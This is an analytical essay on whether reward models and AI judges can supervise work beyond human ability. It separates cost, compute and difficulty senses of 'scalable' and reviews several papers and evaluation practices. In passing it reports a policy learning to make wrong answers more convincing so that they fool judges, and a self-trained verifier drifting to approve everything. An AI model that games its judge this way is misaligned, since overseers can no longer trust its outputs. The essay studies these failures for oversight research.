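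Another student had a performance gap recovered of 1,537.5% on its own dataset and a negative transfer score on a different one. The formula divides by the difference in accuracy between the weak teacher and the ceiling, so a percentage that large arises when the difference is close to zero. It is a poor measure of how much the student learned.

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning replaces the strong model's general features with features specific to the training data, so they added a penalty for moving its internal representations away from their original values. In one test, this raised the student's lead over its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The method was best or joint best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student still did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on a new dataset.

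Similar trouble can arise when the policy improves. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most judges trained on answers from current models had difficulty with answers from later models, while answers from older models were relatively easy. All the judges did somewhat worse on questions they had not seen in training. A reward model faces both changes if its policy improves and moves on to harder tasks.

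*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) trained language models on questions from one difficulty band and tested them on others. Models trained on easy questions did not improve consistently on hard ones, and in some datasets training on the hardest questions lowered scores on the easiest. These models answered questions rather than judging answers, so the results don't contradict Sun and colleagues, who expected judging to transfer better.

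*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives three conditions for training on a substitute task to work. Good performance on the substitute has to correlate with good performance on the real task, that correlation has to hold when the model moves from training to use, and the performance itself has to carry over. As with the software company's code changes, developers can test these conditions directly only on work that people can assess. Mathematics has a similar gap on the hardest problems. Earlier tests of step-by-step checking consisted largely of problems with a single answer, so *Hard2Verify* (2025) built a benchmark of frontier models' solutions to difficult, mostly open-ended problems.

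### Compute and hard tasks

With enough compute, a reward model might avoid repeating its labellers' mistakes, which is quite plausible if those mistakes are random. Suppose reviewers choose the correct change 80% of the time and err at random on the rest. The best prediction of their choices still favours the correct change, so a model that predicts them well will rank the changes correctly.

Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose 80% of reviewers prefer a tidy change that contains a bug. A reward model that gives the tidy change a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of about 0.50 on such pairs, the lowest possible. A model that detects the bug and gives the correct change 0.8 has a loss of about 1.33. More training on these labels therefore pushes the model towards the mistake, while the falling validation loss looks like progress. The falling losses on planted errors in the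 WorldPM experiments are good evidence that large models can learn to detect flaws, but people had already identified those flaws, so the results don't show whether models can detect flaws that reviewers miss.

The evidence suggests that stronger judges do not make fewer mistakes in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more correlated as their capabilities improved, and that judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Hossain and colleagues found more dependence among accurate frontier judges than in their main group of ten, even when the judges came from different providers.

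*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of judge, at scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the main decision model, even at high effort, and errors stayed correlated when the researchers moved to each vendor's higher tier. The researchers measured errors against human ratings and could not establish what caused them. Some may reflect the raters' unwritten conventions. If so, the judges lacked information that more thinking could not supply.

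The remaining question is whether a method that works on hard tasks will also improve with compute. *The Sweet Lesson*, a blog post, comes close to requiring this. It starts from Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" and concludes that solutions to AI safety should get better as developers spend more compute on them. Its examples include a debate protocol in which a longer debate gives people more confidence that the debaters are being honest, and interpretability tools that find a model's most important features first and keep adding detail. Another example is a contest between teams attacking and defending a system's safeguards, where a longer contest gives a better estimate of the risk.

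A reader asked in the comments what was new, since people already call this scalable alignment. Someone replied that scalable oversight, meaning supervising systems beyond human ability, isn't necessarily the same as reliably turning compute into better alignment. They added that techniques such as debate often do improve with compute, but that researchers have hoped for this without saying so, rather than requiring it.

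The proof checker Lean can correctly check a proof far beyond human ability, but running it a thousand more times won't make its verdict more correct. It becomes more useful as a reward only if a person or model translates more of the task into Lean. More compute could improve the assistants at each stage of recursive reward modelling, but people would still compare outputs at the same speed.

*The Sweet Lesson* also requires that the result a method approaches with unlimited resources be safe, a condition that compute scaling alone leaves out. The post proposes using theory to work out what that result is, and experiments to check whether the theory's assumptions hold in practice. For example, one of its questions about debate is whether training reaches the outcome that the theory predicts.

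The post distinguishes its argument from one about which problems to work on. *Safetywashing* found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so progress on them may need no special effort. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* recommends working on safety problems that general progress won't solve. For reward models, this would mean focusing less on random labelling errors, which better models and more data can overcome, and more on errors that labellers share. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that safety research needs ways to use compute to improve honesty, monitoring and adherence to people's intentions, and doubts that a single clever idea would be enough.

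A comment on *The Sweet Lesson* suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback also improves with compute, citing Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models reduced the gap between the policy's score and its true quality. But that experiment treated the gold evaluator's scores as the truth, so it can't show that larger reward models correct a judge's mistakes.

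## Where claims of a scalable reward model run the senses together

Suppose a vendor offers the imaginary software company a reward model, with this argument:

1. Human labels are the bottleneck in training coding agents.
2. This reward model needs no human labels.
3. Its score on a benchmark of code changes rises steadily with compute.
4. It can therefore supervise agents whose changes no reviewer can judge.

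The fourth statement does not follow from the first three. The first two concern labelling cost and the third concerns compute, but the fourth is about task difficulty.

### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

Reviewers can be a bottleneck because there are too few of them or because their verdicts are wrong. One way to tell which is to ask whether unlimited free hours from the same reviewers would solve the company's problem. If they would still approve changes with hidden faults, the problem is their competence rather than their number.

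The vendor's first premise is most plausible as a claim about quantity. The company's agents write 100,000 changes a week, far more than its reviewers can compare. A reward model that needs no labels could score them all, so the second premise offers a solution. But the aim is still to reproduce the verdicts reviewers would give if they had time.

The conclusion requires the first premise to mean that reviewers can't judge the changes correctly, but then the second premise, that the reward model needs no labels, doesn't solve the problem. If reviewers' verdicts are wrong, the company has a reason to stop using them, but it still needs a source of correct ones. A rule that always prefers the shorter change also needs no labels, and that doesn't make its verdicts correct.

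The vendor would be partly right to reply that removing mistaken labels removes a limit on the reward model, because a model that never saw the reviewers' labels can't have learned their shared mistakes from them. But it can still learn mistakes from whatever replaced the labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that when the verifier in a training system called SPELL learned only from majority votes among its own verdicts, errors accumulated until it marked every answer correct. SPELL limits this drift by checking the verifier's updates on questions that a simple rule can grade, which requires having such questions.

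The same survey describes a policy trained against a judge that had no reference answers. The policy learned to make wrong answers more convincing without becoming more accurate, and its errors could also fool judges from other model families. Neither failure involved a mistaken human label.

### What the benchmark can establish

A benchmark needs an answer key, so somebody must know which change in each pair is correct. Suppose the vendor's benchmark has 2,000 pairs and the reward model gets 95% of them right. If the pairs are a random sample of the changes that engineers can judge, the model's accuracy on all such changes is probably within about one percentage point of 95%. With 200,000 pairs, the margin would shrink to about a tenth of a point, but the benchmark still wouldn't include any changes that engineers can't judge.

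If those make up 10% of the agents' work, the reward model's accuracy on all the work could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%. More test pairs of the same kind would hardly narrow this range. More compute might raise the 95% accuracy on the rest of the work, but the company still wouldn't know how it had affected accuracy on that 10%.

For example, one reward model might have learned to detect faults, and another to detect only the faults that engineers notice. They would get the same score on any benchmark where engineers had noticed every fault, and both scores could rise with compute. They would differ only on changes with faults that engineers miss.

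The vendor's argument holds only if accuracy on changes people can judge carries over to changes they can't. This could be true. Sun and colleagues' reward models, for instance, scored harder maths problems than the ones they had learned from. But the vendor would need evidence for it beyond the benchmark score.

With that evidence, the first two premises would be irrelevant to the conclusion. A reward model that correctly scored changes nobody could judge would be just as good a supervisor even if training it had taken 500,000 human labels.

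### Hidden expert answers

The vendor could offer better evidence from a form of sandwiching, in which novices supervise the reward model on questions whose expert answers stay hidden until the end. If the reward model is right where the novices are wrong, that is evidence that it scales to harder tasks.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* lists GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of questions that need expert knowledge, as useful outside checks on models trained with little human feedback. It also notes that experts set the standard for these tests, so a good result shows that a policy's abilities carry over to expert questions, but not that its training reward was independent of people.

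Success on hidden answers shows that a method can get from a novice's ability to an expert's. The vendor's conclusion requires it to go beyond an expert's ability, and that step may be different. Language models are trained on a great deal of expert writing, so a reward model may recognise an expert's answer from that training. No such writing exists for a question that nobody has answered. Test writers also need questions with settled answers, which excludes many judgements, such as whether a software design will suit a company in ten years.

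The experts' answers also have to stay hidden while developers choose their method. If developers try 20 versions and keep the one that agrees best with the experts, the experts have helped to supervise it. A fair test would use one set of expert answers to choose the method and another to evaluate it.

Developers can learn more by reporting accuracy at different levels of difficulty than by reporting a single average. Suppose a reward model supervised by novices is right on 94% of questions that take an expert six minutes, 90% of those that take an hour and 86% of those that take ten hours. Accuracy falls by four points for each tenfold increase in time, so if the trend continued, it would be 78% on questions that take 1,000 hours. The trend might not continue if longer questions bring a new kind of error, but the projection is still more useful for making decisions than the 90% average.

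In some fields, developers can even test a reward model on questions that no expert can answer yet. They could record its scores for new mathematical proofs, then wait until someone has translated the proofs into Lean. Nobody would have known whether the proofs were correct when the model scored them, so its training data couldn't have contained the answers. However, the test covers only the proofs that people manage to translate, and it would be too slow for recommendations about laws.

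### The ladder of reward sources

The title of the August 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision: A Path toward Superintelligence*, sounds like the vendor's conclusion. The survey's main question is how reasoning models can keep improving when human supervision can't keep pace with the "scale and difficulty" of their experience. It also describes a possible route to growth beyond the "bandwidth and expertise" of supervisors. Both phrases combine a shortage of supervisors' time with a shortage of their ability.

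The survey's definition is much narrower. By scaling beyond human supervision, it means that fewer parts of the learning process need continued human input. It arranges training methods on a ladder of five levels, according to which parts still do, and lists the minimum evidence that a claim at each level should provide:

| Level | Source of the reward or training tasks | What people still supply | Minimum evidence about the reward |
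|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | A human answer, preference or judgement for each training example | A new target for every new task | Quality, agreement and coverage of the labels |
| L1 | A reusable evaluator, such as a reward model or a language-model judge | The preferences or criteria behind the evaluator | Its accuracy, calibration, robustness and bias on separate data |
| L2 | The model's confidence, agreement between its answers, an existing reference, or the outcome of running its work | Most tasks and environments, and often the references or tests | Checks suited to the source, such as whether confidence matches correctness |
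| L3 | Tasks and environments generated or found during training | Broad goals, limits and starting conditions | Agreement with an independent checker or occasional human audits |
| L4 | Rewards, tasks and policy that all adapt to one another | Intentions, safety limits and independent oversight | Any drift between the internal reward and an outside evaluation |

A single project can use several levels. Ordinary reward modelling uses L0 preference labels to build an L1 evaluator. A program that automatically compares maths answers with a key is still at L0 if somebody has to write an answer for each new problem.

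A higher level does not mean a harder task or a more reliable reward. A mathematician who spends six months checking a proof supplies L0 supervision on a very difficult task, while a model that takes a majority vote on its answers to primary-school sums uses an L2 reward. Lean's proof checking is also L2, but it accepts only proofs of the statement it was given, whereas a majority vote can reward a wrong answer.

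The survey explains that the ladder doesn't measure capability, reliability or alignment, and concludes that "reward cost, reward independence, and reward validity are distinct properties" that researchers must evaluate separately. Its title and main question conflate the senses of "scalable", although its definition and analysis distinguish them. Anyone who cites the survey as evidence that rewards stay correct beyond human ability is relying on the title.

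### AI feedback as scalable oversight

The position paper *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is less careful. Its definition of superalignment is clearly about task difficulty, since it describes learning from "noisy-labeled" data in a scalable way when a task is too complex for experts to label and the model is stronger than the experts.

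They then divide proposals for scalable oversight into three types: breaking a task into simpler parts, having AI systems debate each other, and AI feedback. In AI feedback, a powerful model produces labels or critiques according to principles that people wrote, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI.

AI feedback replaces human labels, but it counts as oversight of work that experts can't label only if it judges that work correctly, and the passage cites no result showing that it does. Huang and colleagues also suggest using critic models to help human annotators, which better fits the term "oversight". A critic that points out a flaw can improve a person's judgement if the person can confirm the flaw, whereas a model that only supplies the label doesn't improve it.

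The word "noisy" also makes the problem sound too easy, because it suggests random errors rather than mistakes that experts share. Competition-level programming, one of the paper's examples of an extremely difficult task, is a poor fit too, because tests can check many such programs.

Huang and colleagues also cite OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment with GPT-4. They report the encouraging result for language tasks but omit the much weaker one for reward models, which matters more to anyone hoping to build a reward model this way.

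They mistakenly classify a method by the problem they hope it will solve, but they don't claim that it has solved the problem. They call OpenAI's study very preliminary, and list as open questions whether anyone can build a critic that works on every task and how people can get reliable help with extremely hard tasks.

### A definition credited to the wrong paper

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, credit the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues with asking how to supervise systems whose capabilities may exceed evaluators' ability to assess correctness, but that paper defined scalable oversight in terms of cost. In their next sentence, Overman and Bayati turn to cost themselves, arguing that if oversight is costly, it is crucial to understand when and how much to apply it. Elsewhere they cite Shlegeris for the view that human attention is the scarce resource.

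The mistaken attribution has little effect on their argument about when to use oversight. In their model, an agent decides at each step whether to act or ask, while a person decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The person can change the agent's action only if the agent asks and the person chooses to oversee. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the two sides' rewards, when the agent benefits from acting more independently, the person is no worse off.

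Overman and Bayati say they are particularly interested in cases where the agent is far more capable than its user, such as when a novice programmer relies on an AI system for a complex project. Their experiments mostly don't test such cases. In one simulation, an agent has to cross a grid without entering forbidden squares, and the overseer corrects it by choosing at random among safe moves. The overseer must therefore know which moves are safe, though not which is best.

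In another experiment, language models played both the agent and the person. The agent learned to ask in 99.4% of risky situations and only 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated person learned a similar pattern of oversight. This is good evidence that the two can learn to save attention for the cases that need it, but it isn't evidence that a person can judge those cases correctly.

### Authors who keep the senses apart

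*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, a survey for statisticians, calls AI feedback scalable because it is much cheaper than the human evaluation it is meant to approximate. The survey's evidence comes from tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. In its notation, AI feedback replaces the probability that a person prefers an answer with a model's version of that probability, so human preference is still the standard. The survey warns that a biased or overconfident judge can distort training, and notes that many systems keep some human supervision for this reason.

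It also calls human comparisons "more scalable" than asking people to write ideal answers, because comparing two answers is often much easier. This is again a point about cost, so authors can reasonably call a method scalable even when people supply every label.

Fan and colleagues, who trained reward models on web text, come closer to combining the senses. They conclude that their work shows the "feasibility and promise" of doing without "costly and potentially unreliable" human annotations. "Costly" concerns the quantity of labels, and "unreliable" concerns the competence of the annotators. Their results support the first point, since the reward models improved without new annotations. But they measured the improvement on benchmarks where somebody had already decided which answers were better, so they can't show that web text is a more reliable source of judgements than people. They call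 the work a pilot study and don't claim that it can supervise superhuman systems.

Rahman and colleagues make a claim about compute and test it directly. In the main comparison, the same verifier checked every solution, so the improvement in their reward model came from repeating the checks, not from a stronger verifier. Repetition also helped when the verifier was no larger than the model that wrote the solutions, raising the F1 score from 61.8 to 65.1. They conclude that extra verification compute is a viable alternative to training with known answers. The words "without ground truth" in their title mean that the method doesn't look at the answers to these maths problems, although people know them.

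*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses "scalability" in another sense, to mean that a reward keeps improving the policy as training data grows. With a rule-based reward, the average maths score rose from 58.2 after training on 20,000 examples to 63.1 on 60,000, then fell to 51.7 on 100,000. On questions from several subjects, it fell from 26.2 to 16.9. With a learned reward model, performance kept improving. The paper infers that learned rewards have "inherent" advantages in scalability, though one set of experiments is limited evidence for such a general conclusion. It doesn't claim that the result applies to labelling costs or superhuman tasks.

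### How common is the mistake?

These seven works were hand-picked, so they can't show that researchers often conflate the senses. Huang and colleagues make a clear slip in how they classify AI feedback, as do Overman and Bayati in how they describe the 2016 paper. The survey with the ladder has a misleading title but a careful analysis, and the other four works are reasonably clear about which sense they use. Even if the seven had been a random sample, two slips would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 71%.

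A proper count of how often papers run these senses together would start with a random sample of papers that call a reward method scalable. Two readers could independently record what each paper measured and concluded, then compare notes. They would also have to distinguish a loose use of "scalable" in an introduction from a conclusion that depends on the word.

None of the passages discussed here contains all four steps of the vendor's argument. A reader can still assemble the argument by citing one work for the low cost of AI feedback, another for gains from compute, and a third for the need to supervise superhuman systems. Each citation may be accurate, but together they don't support the conclusion.

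### Why the senses get mixed up

These senses are easy to run together because they share a word. *Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025), a survey of how developers adapt language models after their initial training, uses "scalability" in discussing mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. One version of DeepSeek's model has 236 billion parameters but activates 21 billion at a time. "Scalability" here means making a model larger without a matching increase in computation, which has nothing to do with labels or human ability. Someone who also reads work on scalable oversight will see the same term used with a very different meaning.

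Citations can spread the confusion. The 2016 paper is a natural citation for scalable oversight, whichever definition an author has in mind. If later authors copy both the definition and the citation from Overman and Bayati, a paper about the cost of evaluation will appear to support claims about superhuman systems.

Researchers also offer language-model judges as a way to save labelling time, to use extra compute by repeating judgements, and to help people find mistakes. Success at one of these can look like success at the others. In the framework that Huang and colleagues propose, one model writes questions to expose another's weaknesses, a critic model gives feedback on the answers, and human experts supervise only a small proportion of cases. That proportion could be small simply because experts' time is expensive, but the framework is also meant for tasks that experts can't label reliably.

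The confusion is more understandable because the problems often occur together. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* points out that longer reasoning costs more to evaluate, and that people may need a model's help to find errors in work near or beyond expert level. If the training examples are 200-page proofs, they can be too long for people to check every one and too difficult for most reviewers. A developer whose system writes such proofs has both problems at once and may not distinguish between them.

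Cost and compute are also much easier to measure. A developer can count the hours on an invoice or plot a benchmark score against the number of checks, but measuring correctness on work that nobody can judge requires some later or indirect source of answers. A paper can therefore give precise figures for cost and compute while mentioning tasks beyond human judgement only in the introduction, as motivation. Readers may then take the figures as evidence that the reward model works on those tasks.

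### What each claim should report

Developers who make a claim about labelling cost should report human hours as well as the number of labels. They should include the hours spent on discarded labels, test sets and written criteria, and list any public labels as labour that someone else paid for. They should also check how often the reward model agrees with people as the policy's output grows. The software company could have reviewers judge 400 new pairs at each of three points, when its agents write 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 changes a week. If agreement is around 85%, each check would be accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points. At three minutes a pair, the three checks would take 60 hours, which the company should add to the 250 hours it spent on the original labels.

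To support a claim about compute, developers need to train reward models of several sizes on the same labels and forecast the largest one's results before training it. Because static accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness in training, they should also train policies with each reward model, more than once if possible. They have to evaluate those policies with something other than the training judge. The survey with the ladder calls it a circular test to use the same family of judges for training and final evaluation, and recommends a separate judge, a sample of human judgements or a checkable substitute.

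A control run with random rewards would be useful too. The survey reports that random rewards, or rewards for format alone, have improved policies in some settings, apparently because training brought out abilities the models already had. If a policy improves as much with random rewards as with the new reward model, the improvement is little evidence of the reward model's quality. Developers should also count how many different problems the policy can solve given repeated attempts, since reinforcement learning can help a policy find answers more efficiently while narrowing the range of problems it solves.

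For difficulty, the main evidence should be accuracy on tasks that the supervisors can't judge, measured against hidden answers and broken down by how hard the tasks are. Developers should compare this accuracy with that of accepting the policy's answers. They should also report results separately for cases where the supervisors were wrong, because overall accuracy doesn't show whether a reward model can correct its supervisors. If supervisors misjudge 100 of 1,000 cases, a reward model that copies them perfectly gets 900 right but none of those 100. Another that also gets 900 right, with its errors spread evenly, gets 90 of those 100.

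Developers should then train a policy against the reward model and have experts examine the highest-scoring answers, because training tends to expose the reward model's mistakes. The experts should count wrong answers the reward model accepted separately from right answers it rejected. According to the survey, wrong acceptances generally do more damage, because a policy can learn to exploit a pattern of them until its progress stalls or its training collapses, whereas wrong rejections tend to slow learning.
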